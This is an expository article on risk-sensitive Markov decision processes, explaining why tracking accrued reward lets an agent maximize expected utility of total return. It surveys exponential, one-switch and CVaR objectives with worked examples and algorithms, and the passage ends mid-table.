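# Maximizing the utility of total reward in Markov decision processes by tracking the reward accrued so far

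## Why the best action can depend on reward already received

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices under uncertainty and collects a numerical reward after each one. The usual goal is to find the rule for choosing actions that gives the largest expected total reward. Richard Bellman first formulated this problem in the 1950s, and his method, dynamic programming, solves it by working backwards from the last decision.

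Many decision makers care about risk as well as the expected total. Someone living off a single pension fund, for example, would normally give up some expected money for a narrower spread of outcomes. Economists describe such a person with a utility function U, an increasing and usually curved function of the final total, and assume that the person maximizes the expected value of U. When U is curved, standard dynamic programming can choose the wrong action, because the best action may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Adding that amount to the state fixes the problem.

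### The model and the objective

At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the environment as Markov if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A run lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon, and the return is the run's total reward. In discounted problems, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, which is at most 1. The accrued reward y is the part of the return already received.

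A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A state-only policy uses the current state and the time step. A wealth-dependent policy also uses y (the name comes from finance, where y is the investor's wealth). A history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has observed since the start. Any of these policies may also randomize, choosing among actions with fixed probabilities.

The agent aims to maximize E[U(return)]. The classical argument for this objective is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from this theorem. If someone's preferences between lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous, and if mixing the same third lottery into both options never changes the choice, then that person acts as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function. A policy in an MDP is effectively a lottery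 over returns, so the theorem applies to policies too.

An expected utility of 3.2 is hard to interpret because utility has no natural unit. The certainty equivalent, U⁻¹(E[U(return)]), is in units of reward. It is the sure return with the same utility as the risky one. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) motivates risk aversion with a choice between a sure 50 and a 5% chance of 1000. The means are equal, and most people take the sure 50. For an agent with U(x) = √x, the certainty equivalent of the gamble is 2.50. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder) uses the certainty equivalent as the objective. This selects the same policies as expected utility because U⁻¹ is increasing.

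In work on accrued reward, "general utility" means an arbitrary increasing function of the return, which is a single number. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) and *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) use the phrase for a different problem, in which the objective is a function of how often the agent visits each state and action.

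### Why past reward usually drops out

Suppose the agent has collected reward y and will collect a random amount G over the rest of the run. An agent that maximizes the expected total compares policies by E[y + G] = y + E[G]. Since y is the same for every policy still open to the agent, it does not affect which one is best. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows the same step for a starting amount, moving the constant outside the maximization.

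Dynamic programming leans on this. With one step to go, the agent finds the action with the highest expected reward in each state and records that value. With two steps to go, it adds the immediate reward to the expected recorded value of the next state and takes the best action again:

V_t(s) = max over a of E[r + V_{t+1}(s′)]

One number per state and time step is enough, and the policy that comes out is state-only and involves no randomizing.

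When U is curved, the agent compares actions by E[U(y + G)], where y stays inside U, so adding the same amount to two lotteries can reverse their order. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) gives the example of someone who prefers a sure $400 to an even chance of $1000 or nothing. If $400 is added to every outcome, the choice is between a sure $800 and an even chance of $1400 or $400, and the same person could quite conceivably prefer the gamble. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a similar choice in an MDP. The agent reaches the same state with either nothing or €1000 and must choose between a sure €50 and a gamble on €150. They expect most people to take the sure €50 if they have nothing and gamble if they have €1000, a pattern that economists call decreasing risk aversion.

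### A two-step example

In a small example, a fair coin flip gives the agent a reward of 0 or 16. In both cases the agent then arrives in the same state, B, where it chooses between a sure reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The run ends after this choice. The utility of a total reward x is U(x) = √x.

If the coin gave 0, the agent should take the sure 4, since its utility is √4 = 2 and the gamble's expected utility is ½√0 + ½√10 ≈ 1.58. If the coin gave 16, the agent should gamble, even though the state is still B and the options are the same. The gamble now has expected utility ½√16 + ½√26 ≈ 4.550, while taking the sure 4 gives √20 ≈ 4.472.

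There are four deterministic ways to act at B:

| Choice at B | Expected return | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 at y = 0, gamble at y = 16 | 12.5 | 3.275 | 10.72 |
| Always the sure 4 | 12 | 3.236 | 10.47 |
| Always gamble | 13 | 3.065 | 9.40 |
| Gamble at y = 0, sure 4 at y = 16 | 12.5 | 3.027 | 9.16 |

A policy that depends only on the state can produce only the two middle rows. The better of these is always taking the sure 4, which has an expected utility 0.039 lower than that of the wealth-dependent policy, a difference worth about a quarter of a unit of reward. Always gambling has the highest expected return of the four policies, so a risk-neutral agent would choose it.

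The best choice switches at y = 2.25, where both options have an expected utility of exactly 2.5. The agent takes the sure 4 below that level and gambles above it. The gamble is worth a sure 2.50 at y = 0 and a sure 4.70 on top of the 16 at y = 16, and its worth approaches its mean of 5 as y grows. Bäuerle and Rieder give an approximation that explains this increase. The certainty equivalent is roughly the mean minus half the variance times −U″/U′, which measures how sharply U bends at the mean. For the square root this measure is 1/(2x), so the penalty for variance fades as the total rises. At y = 16 the total has mean 21 and variance 25, and the formula gives 20.70, correct to two decimals. The formula is much less accurate at y = 0, where it gives 3.75 instead of 2.50, but it still puts the gamble below the sure 4.

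Randomizing at B does not help a state-only policy. Gambling there raises expected utility by 0.077 after a reward of 16 but lowers it by 0.419 after a reward of 0, and a policy that cannot depend on y must gamble with the same probability q in both cases. Its expected utility is therefore 3.236(1 − q) + 3.065q, which falls as q rises, so the best q is zero.

The argument holds in general for policies that can use the time step. A run passes through any given pair of state and time step at most once, so expected utility is linear in the action probabilities at that pair when everything else stays fixed, and a linear function of probabilities reaches its maximum when one action has probability 1. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step process where the failure is starker than at B, because every state-only policy, randomized or not, earns the same expected utility and a wealth-dependent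 policy earns more. They put the gap at 0.5 on a utility scale from 0 to 4. The last expression in their proof cannot exceed 0.45, so the figure looks slightly too high, though a longer horizon, with its longer utility scale, would allow a gap of 0.5.

Randomizing does help a policy that also ignores the time step and returns to the same state. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which the agent makes the same choice twice and does best to choose differently each time. With their utility values, alternating earns 0.7. A policy that must use the same rule on both visits does best by picking the first action with probability 9/16, which earns 0.481, while the best deterministic policy of this kind earns 0.311. (They print 0.3 instead of 0.7 and 0.21 instead of 0.481 because of a slip in one term, but the ordering still holds.) In this example, randomizing only partly makes up for ignoring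 the time step, and it doesn't help a policy that knows the time step.

### Transforming the total and transforming each reward

Replacing each reward r with √r builds in risk aversion but changes the objective to the expected sum of square roots. At B, the sure 4 adds √4 = 2 to this sum and the gamble adds 1.58 on average, regardless of what the coin contributed earlier. An agent maximizing this objective therefore takes the sure 4 at both y = 0 and y = 16.

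The policies in the top and bottom rows of the table have the same expected sum of square roots, 3.79, but the expected root of the total is 3.027 for one and 3.275 for the other. Both gamble in half of all runs, so the second reward has the same distribution under each: 4 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 10 a quarter of the time. The expected root of the total differs because the policies pair first and second rewards differently. Economists know the issue from models of lifetime consumption. As *Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out, a utility that adds up over periods depends only on the distribution of each period's payoff taken separately. An agent with such a utility would be indifferent between one coin toss that fixes its daily income for life and a fresh toss every morning.

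A third objective applies a risk measure afresh at every step. The agent works backwards, replacing the uncertain future at each step with a sure equivalent and using that number in the step before. If it uses the certainty equivalent of the square root, the gamble at B is worth 2.50, compared with 4 for not gambling, whatever came before, so it never gambles. This objective is attractive because it is time consistent. Roughly, if two plans give the same immediate reward and one is at least as good from the next step on, it must be at least as good today. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a proof that, under a few further conditions, any time-consistent measure must have this step-by-step form. However, *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the value can depend on the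 order in which rewards arrive, and that two policies with identical return distributions can receive different values, which makes the value hard to interpret.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz remark that, without discounting, the nested objective, which applies a risk measure step by step, is equivalent to applying the measure to the total reward. This is true for the measure built on exponential utility but not for others they cover. One counterexample uses conditional value-at-risk at one half, which is the average over the worst half of outcomes, and two fair coin tosses that each pay 0 or 1. When the measure is applied step by step, each toss is worth 0, so the value is 0. When it is applied to the total, the worst half of outcomes is an equal mix of 0 and 1, so the value is 0.5.

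Replacing √r with another reward would not solve the problem in the example. Suppose new rewards, one for the coin flip and one for the outcome at B, add up to the square root of the total. If the coin gives 0, the new reward for getting 4 at B must exceed the new reward for getting nothing there by √4 − √0 = 2. If the coin gives 16, the difference must be √20 − √16 ≈ 0.47. The new reward at B cannot satisfy both conditions, since it does not depend on the coin.

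*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version for infinite discounted runs with γ of at least 0.5, but leaves open whether that bound is necessary. If two reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order by return, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no step-by-step reward reproduces a logarithm, power, quadratic or exponential of the original return.

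The exponential is also a partial exception because it has the form a utility needs if an agent is to ignore the past when comparing futures. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find that such an agent's utility must be a reward for the current step plus a positive multiplier times the utility of what follows. An exponential of the total fits this form because it factors into a part for the past and a part for the future. The square root does not fit, as the reversal at B shows.

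Skalse and Abate also note that rewards can reproduce any transformation of the return in a tree-shaped process, where only one path leads to each state. They give this case little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the resulting reward would not carry over to another one. But the example becomes a tree if we split B into "B with 0 in hand" and "B with 16 in hand", which requires only a running total, not detailed knowledge of the environment. The agent then receives a single reward of √(total) when the run ends, which makes this an ordinary expected-reward problem on pairs (s, y) of state and running total. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that some policy that uses only the time step, s and y does as well as any policy with access to the full history.

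## From exponential utility to plans that are functions of wealth, 1972 to 2008

The first researchers to bring risk into MDPs used exponential utility, under which past reward does not affect which action is best, so they did not need the enlarged state (s, y). Later researchers allowed other utility functions and let the agent keep a summary of its past. They then had to find ways to compute a plan when that summary could take very many values.

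### Exponential utility and constant risk aversion

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximize the certainty equivalent of the return for an agent with constant risk sensitivity. As *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024) explains, they assume the "delta property", under which raising every prize in a lottery by some amount raises the certainty equivalent by the same amount.

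Exponential utility functions have this property, and apart from linear functions they are the only ones that do. One way to write them is U(x) = −b^x, where the base b lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller base means stronger risk aversion. (Many authors write −e^(−λx), which is the same function with b = e^(−λ).) If the agent has y in hand and will collect a further random amount G, then

E[U(y + G)] = E[−b^(y+G)] = b^y · E[−b^G]

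The factor b^y is positive and is the same for every policy still open to the agent, so it cannot change which one is best. Bäuerle and Rieder carry this through the whole run. In terms of reward, their recursion is

h_H(s) = −1

h_t(s) = max over a of E[b^r · h_{t+1}(s′)]

This works like ordinary dynamic programming, with one number per state and time step, except that each reward multiplies the value of the future instead of adding to it. The expected utility of an agent that has accrued reward y is b^y · h_t(s). Taking logarithms to base b turns the recursion into one for certainty equivalents, c_t(s) = max over a of log_b E[b^(r + c_{t+1}(s′))]. This is the nested objective described earlier, which is why, for exponential utility, applying the measure step by step gives the same answer as applying it to the undiscounted total.

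The recursion also lets existing risk-neutral planning software handle exponential utility. Multiplying each transition probability by b^r gives weights that the agent can use in place of the probabilities, planning as if it were risk-neutral. Koenig and Simmons (1994), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning with Probabilistic Decision Graphs*, transformed planning problems with exponential utility into risk-neutral ones so that AI planners of the time could solve them.

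At state B in the two-step example, an agent with exponential utility and base b = 0.9 considers the gamble between 0 and 10 worth the same as a sure 3.74, regardless of the reward from the coin flip, so it always takes the sure 4. An agent with a base above about 0.921 always gambles. No agent with exponential utility needs the wealth-dependent policy that was best for the square-root utility.

Howard and Matheson use the recursion directly for runs of fixed length. For infinite runs, they give a policy iteration procedure that finds the stationary policy whose certainty equivalent grows fastest per step. Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) also uses exponential utility, in a criterion that combines constant risk aversion with a preference for earlier rewards.

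This convenience requires a risk attitude that cannot change with wealth, which can have odd consequences. At any level of wealth, an agent with b = 0.9 turns down an even chance of losing 7 or winning any amount. Losing 7 multiplies b^x by 0.9^(−7) ≈ 2.09, and winning multiplies it by some positive number. The average of the two is always above 1, so the bet is always worse than not betting. Exponential utility therefore cannot represent the decreasing risk aversion that Lazzati and Metelli expect of most people.

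### Kreps's summary of the past

At the other extreme, David Kreps's *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I* (1977) lets utility be an arbitrary function of the whole sequence of states. Kreps generalizes the optimality equations of dynamic programming to this setting, along with value iteration and unimprovable strategies, which the agent cannot improve by changing a single decision.

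With a utility that general, the natural unit for dynamic programming is the history itself. Write h for everything observed so far. The value of a complete history is its utility, and the value of a partial one is

V(h) = max over a of E[V(h followed by a and s′)]

The equation is correct but does little to help the agent. Each history occurs at most once, so the agent never returns to a state and cannot save work by reusing the solution to a subproblem.

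The sequel, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria. II* (Kreps, 1977), deals with stationary plans, which use the same rule at every step. Bäuerle and Rieder report that Kreps recovers a form of stationarity by introducing a "summary space", and they credit him with the idea behind their variable for accumulated cost.

A summary must meet two conditions to replace the history. The agent must be able to update it using only the old summary and the latest step, and the final summary alone must determine the utility of the complete history. Two histories that end in the same state at the same time with the same summary then have the same value and the same best action. The running total y meets both conditions for U(return). Over ten steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible reward sequences but only 11 possible totals.

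Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, write the updated wealth level in a general form as w ∘ r, where w is the old level, r is the reward just received, and ∘ can be any suitable operation. Addition gives the running total. The operation can also append r to a list, which gives the entire history and so always works as a summary, but without any compression.

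### The recursion and why no other policy does better

With y as the summary, the undiscounted problem with horizon H has the recursion

V_H(s, y) = U(y)

V_t(s, y) = max over a of E[V_{t+1}(s′, y + r)]

V_t(s, y) is the highest expected utility the agent can achieve from state s at time t after accumulating reward y. The recursion has no separate term for the immediate reward r because r is added to the accumulated total, and U is applied only once, at the end. V_0(s, 0) is the value for an agent that starts with nothing, and the same calculation gives the values for other starting amounts. If U is linear, V_t(s, y) is y plus the ordinary value of the state, and the recursion reduces to the standard one.

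In the two-step example with U(x) = √x, the recursion finds the same best policy as the earlier table, without listing all four.

To show that no history-dependent policy can do better, we prove a slightly stronger statement by induction from the end of the run: if a history ends at time t in state s with accrued reward y, then any policy's expected utility from that point is at most V_t(s, y), even if the policy uses the full history and randomizes.

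At t = H the run is over. The agent's utility is U(y) whatever happened earlier, so the claim holds with equality.

Suppose the claim holds at time t + 1, and consider a history that ends at time t in state s with accrued reward y. The policy chooses each action a with some probability, which may depend on anything in the history. After action a, the agent receives r and moves to s′. Because the process is Markov, the distribution of r and s′ depends only on s and a. The longer history ends in s′ with accrued reward y + r, so by assumption the expected utility from there is at most V_{t+1}(s′, y + r). The expected utility after choosing a is therefore at most E[V_{t+1}(s′, y + r)], where the expectation is over r and s′. The policy's expected utility is at most a weighted average of these bounds over the actions, so it cannot exceed the largest bound, which is V_t(s, y). The claim therefore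 holds at time t.

If a policy always takes an action that attains the maximum, every inequality in this argument becomes an equality. Such a policy does not randomize and uses only t, s and y, so an agent that knows these three gains nothing from the rest of the history.

The argument does not use the assumption that U is increasing or concave, so it also applies to an agent that cares only about reaching a target, whose utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the target.

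A maximum always exists when there are finitely many actions, but it might not when states and actions are continuous, which Bäuerle and Rieder also allow. They assume bounded costs, a continuous increasing U, compact sets of available actions and some continuity in the costs and transitions. They then prove that an optimal action exists at every pair (s, y) by applying standard results to the ordinary MDP on these pairs.

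### Functional value iteration

The recursion requires a value for every total the agent might have. A table can hold these values if rewards are small whole numbers, but it can grow very fast if rewards are arbitrary amounts. With 50 possible reward amounts, there are more than three million possible totals after five steps if no two combinations of rewards have the same sum.

*Risk-Sensitive Planning with One-Switch Utility Functions* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) proposed replacing the table of values with a function for each state that gives the value at every level of wealth, and running value iteration on these functions. The method handled one-switch utility functions. *Functional Value Iteration for Decision-Theoretic Planning with General Utility Functions* (Liu and Koenig, 2006) extended it to any utility that piecewise linear functions can approximate, with or without exponential tails.

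To update a state s, the algorithm first shifts the next state's curve left by the reward r for every outcome of each action, which turns V(s′, y) into V(s′, y + r). It then averages each action's shifted curves, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. This gives one curve per action, and the algorithm takes the highest of them at each level of wealth. It also records which action is highest on each interval of wealth, which gives the policy.

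Gilbert and colleagues point out that all three operations turn piecewise linear curves into piecewise linear curves. Shifting a curve moves its breakpoints, an average can bend wherever one of the averaged curves bends, and a maximum can add a breakpoint where two curves cross. A finite list of breakpoints, slopes and intercepts therefore describes each curve exactly for every real y, although the list can grow with each update.

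The choice at state B is a small example of the whole procedure. Let U(x) = x for x ≤ 4 and U(x) = 3 + x/4 for x > 4. The run ends after the choice at B, so the curve for the next state is U itself.

For the sure 4, the algorithm shifts U left by 4. Since y is at least 0, the total is at least 4 and always lies on the flatter piece:

value of the sure 4 = U(y + 4) = 4 + y/4

For the gamble, it averages U with a copy shifted left by 10. The copy lies on the flatter piece throughout, but U itself has its breakpoint at 4:

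value of the gamble = ½U(y) + ½U(y + 10) = 2.75 + 0.625y up to y = 4, and 4.25 + y/4 above

With nothing in hand the sure 4 is better, by 4 to 2.75. The gamble's value rises faster, and the lines cross where 4 + y/4 = 2.75 + 0.625y, at y = 10/3. Taking the higher curve gives:

| Accrued reward y | Best choice at B | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10/3 | Sure 4 | 4 + y/4 |
| 10/3 to 4 | Gamble | 2.75 + 0.625y |
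| Above 4 | Gamble | 4.25 + y/4 |

Three line segments now give the best action and its value for every non-negative y, including amounts that no run of the example could produce. One more update accounts for the coin that pays 0 or 16 by averaging the curve for B with a copy shifted left by 16. At y = 0 this gives ½ · 4 + ½ · 8.25 = 6.125, the utility of a sure 12.5. Always taking the sure 4 would give an expected utility of 6, equivalent to a sure 12, and always gambling would give 5.5, equivalent to a sure 10.

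The slopes in the table rise from 0.25 to 0.625 and then fall back to 0.25. The utility function is concave, but the value function is not, because the maximum of two curves can bend upward where they cross. As a result, an agent holding 10/3 just before it reaches B would accept a fair bet to win or lose 2/3. Without the bet, its value is 4.83. With the bet, it has an even chance of 5.25 or 4.67, which averages 4.96. The agent is risk-averse about its final total, but it accepts the bet because a little extra wealth now would make the later gamble more attractive.

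Most utility functions are not piecewise linear, so the agent must plan with an approximation. If the approximation is within ε of the true utility U for every total that can occur, each policy's expected utility changes by at most ε, and the plan that is best for the approximation falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε. If U is concave and the approximation joins points on the graph of U with straight lines, the approximation never lies above U, and the loss is at most ε.

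For U(x) = √x, straight lines joining the graph at 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 lie at most 0.25 below it. The largest gap is between 0 and 1, and everywhere else the gap is at most 1/12. In the two-step example, the approximate utility still leads to the right plan. The sure 4 is still better at y = 0, by 2 to 1.57, and the gamble is still better at y = 16, by 4.55 to 4.44. The bound describes the worst case, and an agent loses nothing when the approximation leaves the order of its options unchanged.

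Exponential tails are allowed because a finite set of straight lines cannot stay close to an exponential curve over an unlimited range. These tails matter in problems where the agent keeps receiving negative rewards until it reaches a goal, so its total loss has no fixed limit.

The method also works for utility functions that jump. Gilbert and colleagues look for the policy that maximizes a quantile of the return, such as the level that the return reaches in 95% of runs. For a fixed target, they give a run utility 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise, so expected utility is the probability of reaching the target. They find the best policy for that target with functional value iteration, then raise or lower the target by binary search. If returns range from 0 to 100, seven targets are enough to locate the best quantile to within 1. Hou (2017), in *Probabilistic Planning with Risk-Sensitive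 Criterion*, studies a closely related problem, the chance of reaching a goal without exceeding a cost limit. He adds the cost so far to the state and reports that his algorithms ran faster than existing ones on random problems, a navigation task and a taxi task built from real data.

### Utilities whose choices switch once

The utilities for which Liu and Koenig first developed their method are known as one-switch utilities. They have the form

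U(x) = x − D·b^x

with D above 0 and b between 0 and 1. This is a linear utility plus D times an exponential one. The decision analyst David Bell proposed the family in 1988 to describe people who are always risk-averse, become nearly risk-neutral as they grow rich, and change their minds at most once between any two options as their wealth increases.

The last property follows from the formula. Suppose the agent has y in hand and compares options that add random amounts F and G to it. The difference in expected utility is

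E[F] − E[G] − D·b^y · (E[b^F] − E[b^G])

Only the factor b^y depends on wealth, and it falls steadily towards zero as y rises, so the whole difference moves in one direction and can change sign at most once. The exponential part determines the sign when the agent is poor, and the means determine it when the agent is rich.

Liu and Koenig (2008), in *An Exact Algorithm for Solving MDPs under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives*, illustrate this with a contestant on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* who has narrowed the last question to two answers. The contestant can leave with $500,000 or guess, with an even chance of $1,000,000 or $32,000. Guessing is worth $516,000 on average. An exponential agent with b = 0.999999 leaves regardless of its wealth. A one-switch agent with the same b and D = 1,000,000 leaves if its wealth is below about $1.35 million and guesses above that.

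The same change appears in −U″/U′, which measures how sharply U bends. For an exponential utility, it is the constant λ = −ln b. For a one-switch utility, it is near λ when wealth is very low and falls towards 0 as wealth rises, so the agent behaves like Howard and Matheson's when poor and like a risk-neutral planner when rich.

Liu and Koenig tested their methods on versions of the blocks world, a standard test problem for planning programs. The version used in both their 2005 and 2008 papers has five blocks, each black or white, and 162 possible states. Moving a block costs 1 and works half the time; otherwise the block falls on the table. Painting a block costs 3 and always works. The goal is a stack of three blocks that is black, white and black from bottom to top. The agent's utility is x − 0.5 · 0.6^x, where x is its wealth, which starts at 0 and falls by the cost of each action.

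The agent starts with a stack that is white, black, black and white from bottom to top, and one separate black block. Its best plan is to move the top white block onto the separate black one and then put another black block on top. If the white block falls on the table, the agent can either keep trying to move blocks, which costs 4 on average but has no upper limit, or repaint two blocks in what remains of the original stack, which costs exactly 6.

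The optimal plan tries the first move up to three times. If all three attempts fail, the agent has spent 3 and switches to painting. A risk-neutral agent would never paint, since moving costs less on average. An agent with only the exponential part of the utility would paint as soon as the first attempt failed. Unlike either of them, the one-switch agent can choose differently in the same arrangement of blocks depending on how much it has spent. It tries another move if it has spent 1 or 2 and paints if it has spent 3.

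### An exact method

In problems that run until the agent reaches a goal, functional value iteration approaches the right curves only in the limit. Liu and Koenig (2008) note that it has no stopping rule and no bound on the error of the resulting policy. They replace it with a method that finishes in finite time and gives exact values for one-switch utilities. An exact method of this kind already appears in Liu's 2005 doctoral thesis, *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives*.

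The method relies on every reward being negative until the agent reaches the goal. Each action then lowers wealth, so the value at one level of wealth depends only on values at lower levels, and the calculation can work upwards from the lowest level. Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards through time for a similar reason, because present values depend on future ones. This method doesn't use the time step, since a run has no fixed length.

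Wealth has no lowest level, so a method that works upwards needs a starting point. Liu and Koenig use the fact that the exponential part of the utility outweighs the linear part when wealth is very low. Below some threshold, the best plan for the one-switch utility is therefore the best plan for exponential utility alone, and this plan does not depend on wealth. If several actions are equally good under exponential utility, the agent chooses among them by expected reward. Ordinary policy iteration finds this plan, and a formula gives a threshold below which it is guaranteed to be optimal.

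From there the algorithm extends the value curves upwards, one segment at a time. On each segment the value is y + m − D·b^y·k, where G is the future reward, m is its expectation and k is the expectation of b^G, so m, k and an action are enough to describe the segment. A new segment can begin where another action becomes better than the current one, at a crossing point that can be computed exactly with a logarithm. It can also begin where the wealth left after an action crosses a breakpoint in the next state's curve, which changes the formula although the action stays the same.

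Both kinds of breakpoint occur in the blocks problem. In the state where the agent chooses between moving and painting, painting is best at wealth of −2.38 and below. Moving is best above that, but its curve has further breakpoints at −1.38 and −0.38. These are one unit apart because a move costs 1. At −1.38, for example, a failed move leaves the agent at −2.38, where it would start painting. The algorithm keeps all candidate breakpoints in a queue and handles the lowest first. Because the costs keep the levels a minimum distance apart, the algorithm reaches the initial wealth after finitely many steps.

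Liu and Koenig's other example is a house with termites. The owner can treat the termites at home for $100, which works with probability 0.25, or hire a professional for $1,000, which works with probability 0.95. Moving to a termite-free house costs $10,000 and always works. The owner starts with zero wealth and has a one-switch utility with D = 10⁻⁹ and b = 0.997.

Repeating the home treatment until it works costs $400 on average, yet its expected utility is minus infinity. Each additional failure multiplies the probability of reaching that point by 0.75 and the exponential penalty by 0.997^(−100) ≈ 1.35. The product is 1.013, so successive terms in the expected utility grow without limit. The same happens if the owner keeps hiring professionals, where the product is 1.009. Among plans that ignore wealth, only the new house has finite expected utility.

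| Plan, stopping at the first success | Expected cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Home treatment until it works | $400 | −∞ |
| Professional until it works | $1,053 | −∞ |
| New house at once | $10,000 | −21,179 |
| Up to two home treatments, then a new house | $5,800 | −17,269 |
| Up to four home treatments, up to two professional visits, then a new house | $614 | −12,587 |
| One home treatment, up to two professional visits, then a new house | $906 | −12,430 |

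Wealth-dependent plans can use the cheap options while limiting how often they fail. Liu and Koenig use the plan with two home treatments to show that the new house at once is not optimal. (They print a utility of −17,193 for it because they round a probability of 0.5625 to 0.56.)

The plan with four home treatments comes from the policy published as optimal, which switches from home treatment to professionals at a wealth of −316.4 and to the new house at −1482. The second threshold is correct to within rounding, but the stated parameters put the first at about −48. The owner should therefore try the home treatment once, hire professionals up to twice and then move, as in the last row. This correction raises expected utility by only about 1% and does not affect the method. The differences between good wealth-dependent plans can thus be small compared with the gap to the best plan that ignores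 wealth.

On the blocks problem, the exact method took about 0.45 seconds on a laptop, compared with about 1.45 seconds for functional value iteration. One problem with 162 states is too little evidence for a general comparison of speed, and Liu and Koenig warn that their method can also be slower. It reliably gives an exact answer, but only for one-switch utilities and problems in which every step has a negative reward. If rewards can be positive or negative, wealth can rise as well as fall, so the method can no longer work upward through the wealth levels in order. A finite optimum is then guaranteed only under extra conditions, which *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) provides mainly for stationary policies.

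Approximation is still the usual method for other utilities and for infinite horizons. In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) find that methods for discounted problems typically discretize the enlarged state or approximate its value function, often without a stopping rule or an error bound.

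## The general theory with discounting and infinite horizons, 2011 to 2014

Liu and Koenig developed their methods for particular families of utility functions and undiscounted rewards. Between 2011 and 2014 Nicole Bäuerle, working first with Jonathan Ott and then with Ulrich Rieder, extended the theory to any continuous, strictly increasing utility function, to discounted rewards and to runs that never end. They worked out when a best policy exists, what the agent has to keep track of, and how closely a finite calculation approximates the value of an endless run.

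### Conditional value-at-risk as a search over thresholds

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of returns, is not the expected value of any fixed utility function, so the recursion on (s, y) does not apply to it directly. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, get around this with a known formula for CVaR. In terms of reward, the formula is

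CVaR = max over k of { k − (1/α) · E[max(k − return, 0)] }

Here k is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of it. The agent must maximize over both k and the policy, in either order, so it can fix k, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall, and compare the results for different values of k. With k fixed, this is an expected-utility problem with U(x) = −max(k − x, 0), which dynamic programming on an enlarged state can solve.

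The agent tracks how much reward it still needs instead of y. After a reward r, the threshold k for the rest of the run becomes (k − r)/γ. The agent divides by γ because a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, so it needs more reward to reach the threshold.

In the two-step example, suppose the agent maximizes the average over the worst half of its returns, which are the runs where the coin gives 0. In those runs, gambling averages 5 and the sure reward is 4, so the agent plans to gamble. A threshold of k = 10 produces this plan. If the coin gives 0, the agent still needs 10 to reach the threshold, and gambling has an expected shortfall of 5, compared with 6 for the sure reward. If the coin gives 16, the agent has already passed the threshold, so its choice at B doesn't affect the objective.

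If the agent reached B with nothing and applied the same objective afresh, it would abandon the plan and take the sure 4, because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is 0. This is why many authors call CVaR time-inconsistent. Bäuerle and Ott point out that the inconsistency disappears if the agent treats k, rather than α, as its measure of risk aversion and updates k after every reward. The original plan then remains the best at each later step.

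Bäuerle and Ott tried the method on a gambler who starts with 5 and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning, and who can bet any whole amount up to the current capital. Betting everything every time, which leaves the gambler with either 160 or nothing, maximizes the average final capital over the worst 87.7% of runs. Never betting maximizes the average over the worst 2.5%. For the worst 71.55%, the best policy averaged 16.7 in 100,000 simulated runs, compared with 9.1 for betting everything.

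The search over k takes a lot of computation because each threshold needs its own dynamic program and the quantity to maximize can have several local peaks. However, Bäuerle and Ott show that changing k changes this quantity by at most (1 + α)/α times as much, so a fine enough grid of thresholds can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use the same two-stage search for a wider family of risk measures, the optimized certainty equivalents, which includes the mean minus half the variance provided that the return never exceeds its mean by more than 1.

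### When a best policy exists

Bäuerle and Rieder replaced the shortfall with an arbitrary continuous, strictly increasing U. Because they minimize costs rather than maximize rewards, a convex U expresses risk aversion and a concave U expresses risk seeking, the reverse of the usual convention. For example, an agent with U(x) = x² would rather pay a sure cost of 50 than face a 5% chance of a cost of 1000, because the expected value of U is 2,500 for the sure cost and 50,000 for the gamble. An agent with U(x) = √x would take the gamble, because the expected values are then 7.07 and 1.58.

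A cost problem becomes a reward problem if x is minus the cost and the utility is −U(−x). This rotates the graph of U by half a turn, so a convex curve becomes concave, the usual shape for risk aversion. Bäuerle and Rieder also note that the theory works the same way for positive rewards. What follows uses rewards unless it mentions costs.

A problem with infinitely many states or actions may have no best policy. Bäuerle and Rieder assume five conditions that guarantee a best policy exists. Each row of the table gives one condition and a simple problem that violates it and has no best choice.

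| Condition, in terms of rewards | A problem with no best choice |
|---|---|
| U is continuous and strictly increasing | Utility is 1 for totals strictly above 100 and 0 otherwise. For any e from 0 to 1, the agent can get 100 + e with probability 1 − e, and nothing otherwise. |
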